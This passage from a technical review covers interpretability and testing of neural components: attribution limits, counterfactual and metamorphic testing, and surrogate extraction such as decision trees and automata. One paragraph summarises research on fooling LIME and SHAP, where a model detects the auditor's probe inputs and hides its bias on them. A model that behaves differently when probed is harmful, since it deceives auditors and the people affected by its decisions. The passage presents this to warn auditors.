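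If half the background inputs are 0 and half are 1, models A and B each have an average output of 0. At an input of 0.5, both output 1, so the attribution is 1 for both. But raising the input to 0.6 increases A's output and reduces B's.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this argument. For any two ways in which a model might behave near an input, they construct a pair of models that behave in those ways and have the same attribution. Any rule for telling the two behaviours apart from the attributions alone therefore satisfies

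specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Tossing a coin achieves a sum of 1 without looking at the model.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on ordinary trained networks, using five tabular and three image data sets with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising it increased the output and whether it had an unusually large effect. They then tried to predict these results from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the gradient, which is the slope of the output at the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single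 pixel, all the methods were close to chance.

The test of direction put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage by treating a high score as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model with a positive weight βᵢ, the score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is negative whenever xᵢ is below average, although raising xᵢ would still raise the output. Dividing the score by xᵢ − μᵢ would give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because researchers use the scores this way, so the experiment is good evidence against a common practice. Neither the experiment nor the theorem, which covers every rule, shows that a better rule would fail on ordinary networks.

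They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the component directly. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L per unit of input. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test with n random queries that never raises a false alarm and detects such an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

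With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a probability of 92%. If ten inputs can change together, the test needs roughly 20,000 queries to reach about 90%, and by the same calculation 20 inputs would need about 200 million. The SHAP values in the paper's tabular experiments used 500 coalitions and 100 background records, or about 50,000 evaluations per explanation. Testing one sensor with direct queries therefore takes far fewer evaluations than SHAP, but testing many sensors together can take far more. The guarantee also requires a value for L, and for a deep network the smallest provable value may be too large to be useful.

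### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often give different results for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often encountered such disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four data sets.

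For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. Agreement on photographs depended on the size of the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of each photograph, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

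One of the measures overstates agreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues counted how many of the top five features two methods shared, but the criminal-justice data have only seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

The methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the output 10a + b, the gradient ranks a first because a has the larger weight, but SHAP normally ranks b first if b varies much more than a. On the tabular data, the disagreements were between two groups of methods. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over nearby inputs, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input.

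*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives a more general account, in which Kernel SHAP is one way of fitting a simple model to a component's outputs around a given input. Methods that alter the input or measure the error differently can produce different attributions. Collecting more samples would not remove these differences. Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended, and the methods still disagreed.

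When methods disagree, the sensible approach is to choose the one that fits the question, but few people seem to do this. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, and the extra training produces a different component. It is easier to defend the paper's more modest position that explanations are signals to use alongside other forms of debugging, validation and verification.

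### Deliberate deception and newer limits

A developer can also exploit these methods to hide a model's bias. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built biased models whose explanations looked harmless. LIME and SHAP both probe a component with artificial inputs, so a model that can distinguish those inputs from real ones can give unbiased outputs on them while remaining biased on real ones. An auditor who doesn't trust the supplier therefore shouldn't rely on an attribution that shows no bias.

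Recent theory suggests that attributions are uninformative about some components even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions the component might be computing, a property closely related to identifiability. They prove that SHAP is not informative if the component could be any decision tree, and that the gradient is not informative if it could be any differentiable function. Explanations can become informative under further conditions. For example, an engineer who knew in advance that the network in the three-sensor example was linear could work out its rule from the attributions.

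Sampling more coalitions would narrow the error bar on a SHAP value but wouldn't solve this problem, because the exact Shapley values were the same for the majority and averaging networks when all three sensors reported 1. The direct-query test is more useful here because its error probability applies to the engineer's question.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint that includes a computer-checked version of its proof, proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example with x₁ = x₂, a model that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₂ are equally accurate, but a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one and x₂ first for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied and is therefore incomplete. After retraining a component, an engineer may find that two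 correlated sensors have swapped places in the ranking even though every test score is unchanged.

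## Counterfactual tests: what happens when an input or condition is changed

An engineer who doubts an attribution can change the input and rerun the component. People call the changed case a counterfactual, but they use the word for three different things. Suppose a car's automatic brake activates because of a plastic bag on the road, and a van hits the car from behind.

- A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the output. Here it might be that the brake would not have fired if the bag had looked 10 cm narrower.
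- Counterfactual test and evaluation puts the component in a condition that it is unlikely to meet, such as a bag drifting across a snow-covered motorway at night, and checks whether it still behaves acceptably.
- Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, asks what would have happened in this very case. Whether the van would have hit the car anyway depends on the van, its driver and the road as well as on the component.

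### The nearest input that changes the output

A counterfactual explanation is the input x′ closest to the original input x for which the component gives a different output. Such explanations are most familiar from automated lending. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank would have accepted her if she had earned €5,000 a year more and had one fewer loan.

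People can reasonably disagree about which input is closest. Susanne Dandl and colleagues therefore designed a search in 2020 with four objectives. *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on software for such searches, lists them as validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility:

- The output for x′ should reach the desired value.
- x′ should be close to x.
- x′ should differ from x in few features.
- x′ should resemble real data.

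These objectives conflict. Suppose a bank lends if income minus debt is at least €24,000. It refuses an applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €12,000. The table compares three changes that would secure the loan, with straight-line distances in thousands of euros. The most similar earlier applicant earned €38,000 and owed €11,000.

| Income | Debt | Features changed | Distance from the applicant | Distance from the earlier applicant |
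|---|---|---|---|---|
| €36,000 | €12,000 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| €33,000 | €9,000 | 2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| €38,000 | €11,000 | 2 | 8.1 | 0 |

Each row is best on one objective. Dandl's method returns every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all four objectives, rather than adding the objectives into one score. Raz adopted the four objectives in his 2022 talk with William Miller. He noted that the search needs only the model's predictions, but that people who want a single explanation may find several disconcerting.

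Closeness matters because it rules out irrelevant changes. If an explanation also changed the applicant's sex, she might conclude that the bank discriminates, even if sex had no effect on the decision. In a truly closest input, every change is necessary, because undoing an unnecessary one would give an even closer input that still secured the loan.

### Explanation or mistake?

An adversarial example is an input that resembles real data but that a model misclassifies, such as a turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. The same search can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, by minimising

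d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y)

where d is the distance between the two inputs, d′ is the distance between the new output f(x′) and the desired output y, and λ sets the balance between them.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. In their view, the difference is that people can understand a change in salary but not a change in a thousand pixels. Freiesleben disagrees, and considers a classifier that is always right. A search for a counterfactual to a picture of a 3 might find a similar picture that the classifier labels a 9, but that picture really would show a 9, so such a classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. In his doctoral thesis, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (2022), Freiesleben describes an adversarial example as a counterfactual that changes the prediction but not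 the true value.

Freiesleben is right about the definitions, but an engineer can't tell from the search method which kind of input it will return. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. So someone has to supply the correct output for x′. If the correct output changed when the component's output did, the pair of inputs is evidence about decision structure. If it didn't, the component has failed on at least one of the two inputs, which is evidence about its envelope.

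For images, the search usually finds a failure. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale pictures of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and the training pictures cover almost none of them. Pictures from different classes also lie far apart. As Freiesleben explains, the nearest picture with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such pictures.

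Changing how a component is trained can make the results of these tests more meaningful. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, trained an agent for the video game Beamrider with a penalty for outputs that change sharply when the inputs change. In one frame, the agent moved right to avoid an obstacle on its left. The search made it move left by shifting the obstacle to the right, and made it continue ahead by removing the obstacle. These changes make sense to a person, but the paper includes only a few examples. Training with the penalty also produces a different agent, so the method can't explain a component already in service.

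### Removing the most important input

Counterfactual test and evaluation starts from a scenario the tester imagines. Raz and colleagues recommend unlikely and even counterintuitive scenarios, because training never covers every combination of inputs and ordinary tests may leave parts of a network unused.

Raz suggests starting with an attribution, then either removing the input ranked most important or keeping only the least important one. He connects this procedure to two kinds of cause. A cause is necessary if the effect would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it is enough to produce the effect. Raz presents counterfactuals as a way to discover necessary causes, which is what removing an input tests, but keeping only one input tests sufficiency.

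An engineer needs to test both whether a feature is necessary for a label and whether it is sufficient. Suppose a classifier labels a vehicle as military if it has a gun turret or is green, and an attribution method ranks colour first. If the engineer converts the test pictures to greyscale, the classifier still recognises tanks by their turrets, so colour is not necessary. An engineer who stopped there might dismiss the attribution. But the classifier would label a plain green rectangle "military", which shows that colour is sufficient. A more realistic test is to recolour a yellow school bus green in a picture that the classifier labels correctly. Only the colour has changed, so a new label must be due to colour.

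It is often unclear how to remove an input. The emergency-descent controller needs four numbers every second, so an engineer can't delete the altitude, only replace it with another value. SHAP has the same problem when filling in absent features. Retraining the network without the input would avoid the substitution but produce a different component. Raz gives no results for his procedure, but the earlier test with false altitude readings came close to it. In that test, how much the controller needed its top-ranked input depended on the stage of flight.

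### What would have happened in this case

Raz and colleagues illustrate Pearl's question with a reinforcement-learning agent that allocates sensors for monitoring objects in space. In their example, the agent took action A1 and the estimated risk from a target turned out to be high. They ask whether the risk could have been lower if the agent had acted differently.

Raz and colleagues use a twin network, which joins two copies of a causal model. One copy represents what happened and the other what might have happened, and both share background conditions such as the target's activity. Raz and colleagues describe the method without numbers, so the following figures are invented.

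| Target | Share of cases | High risk after A1 | High risk after A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Quiet | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose also that the agent chose A1 without knowing whether the target was active. The calculation has three steps:

1. Update the shared conditions from what happened. High risk after A1 makes an active target more likely, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 66%.
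2. Set the action to A2 in the hypothetical copy, and cut every link by which other variables influence the action. Otherwise, if the agent normally chose A2 for quiet targets, the model would treat A2 as evidence that this target was quiet.
3. Predict the outcome. The probability of high risk is 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.1, or 43%.

For a new case, the probability of high risk after A2 would be only 25%. The probability is higher for this target because it was probably active.

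Even the 43% figure depends on an assumption. Step 3 treats everything except the target's activity as if it were redrawn at random, whereas Pearl's question is about the same case with the same chance events. A sensor glitch that raised the risk under A1 might or might not have raised it under A2. The percentages in the table are compatible with any answer from 37% to 61%. More records would not narrow this range, and no choice of action would make the answer identifiable, because nobody can observe both actions in the same case.

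### Replaying the same case in a simulator

A simulator can run the same case twice, so engineers can observe what a twin network has to infer. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 14 controllers of simulated robot arms, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each of the 8,000 cases consists of two runs with the same task, starting state, random seed and sequence of early movements. In one run, something then changes as the arm approaches an object, such as the target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing.

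The changes reduced every controller's success rate by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows the results for MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after a change.

| | Succeeded with the change | Failed with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without the change | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Failed without the change | 264 | 1,309 |

One model's success rate fell 13.4 points after the change, from 80.3% to 66.9%. The paired runs show that it failed in 20.8% of the cases it would otherwise have solved, and that the change turned 264 failures into successes. Separate sets of runs would give the two success rates but not these figures. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, 11.0 points, but it solved only 26.1% of cases without a change and failed 56.1% of those with one.

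Moving the target or its destination and disturbing the camera usually hurt performance the most. With sensor noise, the success rate of one controller, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. The size or form of the change also mattered. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of each type of change, and the same controller's success rate differed by up to 36.4 percentage points between them. A performance envelope therefore needs to specify the size or form of a change such as a camera shift.

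### When single changes reveal nothing

Suppose a component brakes if there is an obstacle within 20 m or if the car ahead shows its brake lights. On one occasion both conditions hold, and the component brakes. If the tester removes only one condition, the component still brakes because the other still holds. It stops braking only if the tester removes both.

Either condition alone was enough to trigger the braking, so neither was necessary on this occasion. An engineer who defined a cause as something whose removal changes the output would conclude that the braking had no cause.

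To calculate Shapley values, write b = 1 for braking and b = 0 for not braking, and use a baseline in which neither condition holds. Averaged over the two orders of adding the conditions, the obstacle's share is:

½ [b(obstacle only) − b(neither)] + ½ [b(both) − b(lights only)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

The brake lights also receive ½. Unlike the single removals, these values show that the conditions mattered, but they don't fully determine the rule either. Two yes-or-no inputs allow 16 possible rules, and the table shows how many remain after each kind of evidence.

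| Evidence | What follows | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The component brakes when both conditions hold | b(both) = 1 | 8 |
| It still brakes after either single removal | It brakes with either condition alone | 2: brake if either holds, or always brake |
| Each Shapley value is ½ | b(both) = 1, b(neither) = 0, and the two conditions have the same effect alone | 2: brake if either holds, or only if both hold |
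| Single removals and joint removal | All four outputs are known | 1 |
| The nearest input without braking lacks both conditions | No single removal is enough, but removing both is | 1 |

The third row follows because the two Shapley values add up to b(both) − b(neither), which can equal 1 only if the component brakes when both conditions are present and doesn't brake when both are absent. Single removals and Shapley values each leave two possible rules, but only the true rule is on both lists, so together they identify it.

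Here, the nearest input is enough to identify the rule, provided that the search checks every smaller change. It wouldn't be enough if the component braked only when both conditions held, because the search would stop after finding that removing one condition changed the output. The output with neither condition would remain unknown.

Raz's two tests coincide when there are only two inputs, because removing one leaves the other as the only input. With 20 inputs they differ, but neither covers joint removals in general. Twenty conditions have 190 pairs and over a million combinations, so engineers need prior knowledge to choose which to test. Redundant sensors are obvious candidates. A car may cope with losing the signal from either the obstacle or the brake lights and still fail in fog, which can hide both.

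### Testing without knowing the right answer

For many changed inputs, nobody can say exactly what the correct output is. A robot arm, for example, may have hundreds of good paths for picking up an apple. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) proposes five such relations.

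| Change | Expected effect on the robot's path |
|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym ("grab" for "pick") | None |
| Add an object far from the target | None |
| Change the lighting slightly | None |
| Negate the instruction ("don't pick") | A clear change |
| Move the target | A change in proportion to the move |

They compare paths by the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, with neither turning back. If the target moves by a distance m, the distance d between the two paths must satisfy

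αm ≤ d ≤ βm

where α and β are limits that the tester chooses. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, moving an apple by 10 cm should change the path by 5 to 20 cm. A smaller change suggests that the robot has ignored the move, and a larger one suggests that it has overreacted. The relations that expect no effect also need a tolerance, because a robot may not follow exactly the same path twice.

A robot can behave consistently and still be wrong. One that reaches for an orange whenever anyone mentions an apple passes the synonym test. So does one that ignores instructions altogether, though the negation test would catch it. Valle and colleagues ran 9,320 pairs of tests on five models with two simulated robots, and recommend combining metamorphic tests with ordinary checks of whether the robot completed its task.

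In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to driving. They used language models to turn German and Californian traffic rules into relations, for example that a car approaching an intersection should slow down if a red light appears. Other software made the corresponding changes to recorded road scenes and produced short videos. Six fairly small neural networks then predicted a speed and steering angle for each original and edited scene. Their predictions violated the relations in 9.1% to 27.8% of tests, depending on the network and the country.

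These rates are hard to interpret. Fewer than half of the generated tests passed the automatic validity checks, mostly because the edit did not show the intended change. Liang and colleagues also asked 15 licensed drivers to judge 118 valid pairs. The drivers agreed with the automatic verdict in 66.2% of judgements, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They considered the network's behaviour reasonable in about a third of the supposed violations. In one of these, a network kept its speed after the software added snow. In another case, a network satisfied the relation by slowing for a red light, but the drivers expected it to stop.

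### Unlikely conditions and impossible ones

The main objection to counterfactual tests is that an implausible input may provoke behaviour that never matters in use. One of the drivers called an edited scene unrealistic because pedestrians rarely appear in such a place. Liang and colleagues reply that this rarity makes the scene a valid corner case, since road tests and recorded data often omit rare situations.

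The reply is convincing in the pedestrian example. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes a million in about 28 hours, so a scene that occurs once in a million pictures will appear about once every 28 hours of driving, but random test samples will usually miss it. Failures can go undetected for the same reason when an input stays at zero throughout the certification data.

The reply is weaker when the editing software causes the oddity. Some of the edited videos were blurry or unnaturally smooth, and in one the software removed trees to make room for pedestrians. A violation in such a video may reveal a weakness to editing errors that no car will encounter.

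Separating unlikely inputs from impossible ones is helpful, but which inputs are impossible depends on the sensors as well as the world. Two altimeters on the same aircraft can give different altitudes if one is faulty, even though the aircraft can only be at one altitude. An engineer should therefore keep a physically impossible input in the test set if a plausible fault could produce it.

Whether an impossible input is useful depends on the purpose of the test. It should not count towards a failure rate, because it is outside the operational profile, but even a plain green rectangle can be informative about a network's decision structure. Because the network may follow a different rule on artificial inputs than on real ones, the engineer should confirm the finding with an input closer to normal use, such as the recoloured bus.

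### From loans to moving machines

Raz said in 2022 and again in 2023 that examples of counterfactuals were still "discrete transactions" such as mortgage applications. He called for work on dynamic systems that operate in real time with noisy inputs.

Research on counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning is still fairly limited. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative sequence. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) write that researchers had applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

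Gajcin and colleagues tried four search methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five simulated docking stations. Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states tested. Three methods searched the states the agent could reach from each starting state. Their results were all plausible, but each explanation took between 35 and 191 s. The fourth method needed many hours of training and then took less than a millisecond per explanation, but 18% of its results broke basic constraints, such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold. The emergency-descent controller issues a command every second, so the slower methods could explain its decisions only after the flight.

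Other recent work examines changes to whole sequences of actions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets users ask what would have happened under a different control strategy, such as a simple on-off controller. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) generates alternatives to an agent's path in two standard simulated control tasks. In one of them, Acrobot, every alternative took longer than the path its method selected, which the paper interprets as proof that the agent had followed the optimal path. That conclusion is too strong, because there may be a better path that nobody tried. Raz and colleagues likewise found the descent controller's shortfall only by computing the true optimum.

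The remark is out of date for tests that change a condition. The robot and driving studies cover thousands of cases, and *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes metamorphic testing frameworks for drones, though it identifies the difficulty of writing comprehensive, safety-relevant relations as a major limitation. Raz and his colleagues had published a counterfactual test of a dynamic system, the false-altimeter test, six months before the 2022 talk. But the robot, driving and descent studies all used simulators or edited recordings, so they don't show how the same controllers would respond to such changes on physical machines.

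## Surrogate models: replacing the component with a structure people can read

Attributions and counterfactual tests narrow down a component's decision structure but usually don't produce an explicit rule. A surrogate model provides one as a decision tree, a state machine or a set of equations. Building a surrogate is system identification in the strict sense, where the candidates are readable models and the data are the component's own outputs. Recovering a network's weights would give a more exact copy, but it would be as hard to read as the original. Surrogates that guide a test search don't have to be readable and only need to run with little compute.

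The usual test of fit is fidelity, the share of fresh inputs on which the surrogate and the component give the same output, whether or not that output is right.

### Questioning a network to grow a tree

A decision tree tests one condition at a time, such as whether visibility is below 500 m, and the results lead to a leaf that holds the output. Algorithms that grow trees directly from records soon run short of data, because each test divides the records further. Four yes-or-no tests split 303 patients into 16 branches, with an average of about 19 patients in each. A trained network removes this shortage because it can label as many synthetic inputs as the algorithm needs.

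Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, based their TREPAN algorithm on this idea:

1. The network labels all the training examples.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A leaf with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so it comes before one with 40% and 95%, which scores 0.02.
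3. TREPAN invents inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, and the network labels them, until there are at least 1,000 examples.
4. TREPAN adds the question that best separates the labels. The question may combine conditions, as in "do at least two of these three hold?"
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until each leaf almost certainly contains only one class or the tree has 15 questions.

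In step 3, TREPAN draws each feature from its own distribution, so it can produce the same unrealistic combinations as SHAP with independent filling.

The table shows the results for four tasks. The last column can be calculated from the others, because with two classes exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. On promoters (stretches of DNA where a gene's activity starts), the two models disagree on 14.3% of examples and the network is 3 points more accurate, so the tree is right and the network wrong on (14.3 − 3.0)/2, or 5.65%, of examples. The network is wrong on 9.4% in total, so both are wrong on 3.75%.

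| Task | Network accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Accuracy of a tree grown from the data | Fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 40% |

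The extracted trees were about 1 to 3 points less accurate than the networks and averaged only 9 to 12 questions. For protein-coding DNA, the tree grown directly from the data had 155 questions. But an engineer who used the promoter tree to learn where the network fails would miss most of its errors.

### Controllers, where some mistakes cost more

Copying a controller is harder because one wrong action can ruin everything that follows. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example in which the worse of two surrogates scores higher on plain fidelity. In a small version of it, a controller starts in the middle of a corridor, takes eight steps left and turns through a side door to a reward of 30. A surrogate that always goes left matches the controller in nine of its ten moves, but it passes the door and earns nothing. A surrogate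 that always goes right matches the controller in only one move out of ten, but it earns 29.5 at the other end.

Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore weights each state by

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect after taking action a there. If a state is worth 20 and the worst action would still leave 19, its weight is 1. If the worst action would cause a crash and leave nothing, its weight is 20. VIPER works in rounds:

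1. Run the network in a simulator and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Sample the records in proportion to their weights and fit a tree to the sample.
3. Let the tree control the system, and add the states it reaches to the records, labelled with the network's actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the best tree.

Step 3 matters because the tree's errors take it into states that the network rarely visits.

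On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) that matched the network's perfect score over 50 games. Without the weights, the same approach needed 7,967 nodes. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4% lower than the network.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reduced a grid controller to a tree with 199 nodes. The tree chose the same action as the original controller in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when any of the top three actions counted, but a controller that carries out one action at a time needs the right one. A random forest with 190,628 nodes agreed in only 63.3% of states, so a larger surrogate is not always more faithful.

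*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a 2026 study of an inverted pendulum, replaced a network that varies its force smoothly with a tree that chooses from fixed force levels. The tree's forces followed the network's closely and the pole stayed up, but the tree switched rapidly between levels. A real motor might not tolerate rapid switching, and a fidelity measure that scores each state separately would miss it.

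### A model check of five drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted decision trees to prove properties of them. Five simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 questions and chose the same action as its network in 97.9% of 20,000 fresh cases. Each message was one of 128 codes, and agreement was only about 85% when messages could take any value.

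A model checker, which calculates the probability of an event from a system's rules, gave a 0.3% chance of a collision per mission. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 missions and found 0.2%. They also prove a bound that connects the two systems:

collision probability of the networks ≤ collision probability of the trees + Hd

where H is the number of steps and d the share of decisions on which tree and network disagree. Here Hd is 200 × 0.021, or 4.2, and a probability can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To guarantee their limit of 1%, d would have to be at most 0.0035%, or one disagreement in about 29,000 decisions.

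The case for the networks' safety therefore rests on the 10,000 simulated missions, which an engineer could have run without extracting any trees. Two inconsistencies in the results are also reasons for caution. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that errors in modelling neighbouring drones could raise the collision probability for seven drones by as much as 1.68 percentage points, yet they say the total would remain below 1%, which is impossible with an increase that large. And with three targets, "capture at least three" and "capture all" within 200 steps should be the same property, but the first passes at a threshold of 70% and the second reaches only 43.8%.

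### Learning a state machine by asking questions

A tree suits a component that takes a fixed list of inputs. A natural surrogate for a component that reads a sequence is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads each symbol. Each state means either "accept" or "reject".

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the component accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, requests a sequence on which it is wrong.

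Suppose a component reads a series of sensor reports, each "ok" or "fault", and accepts the series unless it contains two faults in a row. L* first queries the component on the empty series and each single report. The component accepts them all, so the first hypothesis is a one-state machine that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "fault, fault". This shows that one more fault can change the result, so L* then queries each series both as it stands and with a fault added.

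| Reports so far | Accepted? | Accepted after one more fault? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | A |
| Ok | Yes | Yes | A |
| Fault | Yes | No | B |
| Fault, ok | Yes | Yes | A |
| Fault, fault | No | No | C |
| Fault, fault, then either report | No | No | C |

Series with the same pair of answers share a state. The result is a machine with three states, and it is correct.

A neural network can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries, because there are infinitely many sequences to compare. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a substitute for equivalence queries that works for recurrent networks, which store what they have processed as a list of numbers. The method divides the possible lists into regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a second, rough automaton.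 When the two automata disagree about a sequence, the method runs the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample; otherwise, the method splits a region to refine the rough automaton. The search ends when the automata agree, but their agreement doesn't prove that either matches the network.

In 36 of 54 experiments on small random languages, the extracted automaton was identical to the one that defined the training task. In a test with a harder language, Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, their method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

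The email automaton failed as a surrogate. L* had reached 134 states when time ran out, and the automaton's accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. But each automaton L* produced along the way provided sequences worth trying, so even the unfinished identification tested the component better than the test set did.

The method works best when the network has learned something a small automaton can express. No finite automaton can recognize balanced brackets at every depth, because each extra level of nesting requires more states. When Weiss and colleagues tried to extract an automaton from a network trained on brackets, almost every counterexample deepened the nesting by one level, and one revealed an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. Language models are also difficult because of their large vocabularies. With 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), even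 an automaton with ten states would have a million transitions to check.

### Linear models of generated text

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, avoid this problem by treating text as a moving point:

1. An embedding model converts each token of a response into a list of numbers, which they reduce to the few directions that vary most.
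2. They add nonlinear combinations of these numbers, such as squares and products, to form a longer list z(k) for token k.
3. They find the matrix A for which A z(k) best predicts z(k+1). They fit one matrix to correct responses and another to hallucinated ones, which present false statements as fact.
4. For a new response, they compare the total prediction errors of the two matrices. The matrix with the smaller error indicates the class.

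The fitted equation is the state-space model from control engineering without its input term. In *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, Akrout and Wilson (2026) calculate how many tokens the comparison needs. A simple case shows why the order of the tokens matters. Suppose one number per token follows one of two rules:

y(k+1) = 0.1 y(k) + noise
y(k+1) = −0.1 y(k) + noise

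If the noise is the same for both rules, the values have the same average and spread, so a classifier that ignores order can do no better than chance. But neighbouring values tend to have the same sign under the positive rule and opposite signs under the negative one. Comparing prediction errors would give the wrong answer about 5% of the time after 270 tokens and 1% after 540.

In general, Akrout and Wilson prove that the number of tokens needed for an error probability of ε grows no faster than

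(σ⁴/δ⁴) × log(1/ε)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, assumed to average zero, and δ² is the average squared difference between the two matrices' predictions. The result is a scaling law with an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a number of tokens for any particular language model. It may also be pessimistic. Changing the coefficients in the example to ±0.05 would quadruple the number of tokens needed, while the formula allows it to rise sixteenfold.

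Akrout and Wilson checked part of the theory on HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated responses. For three embedding models, the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, grew with the square root of response length, so quadrupling the length doubled the separation. But the theory assumes that the same rule applies throughout a response. If a long answer is correct except for one invented date, extra tokens may make the error harder to detect.

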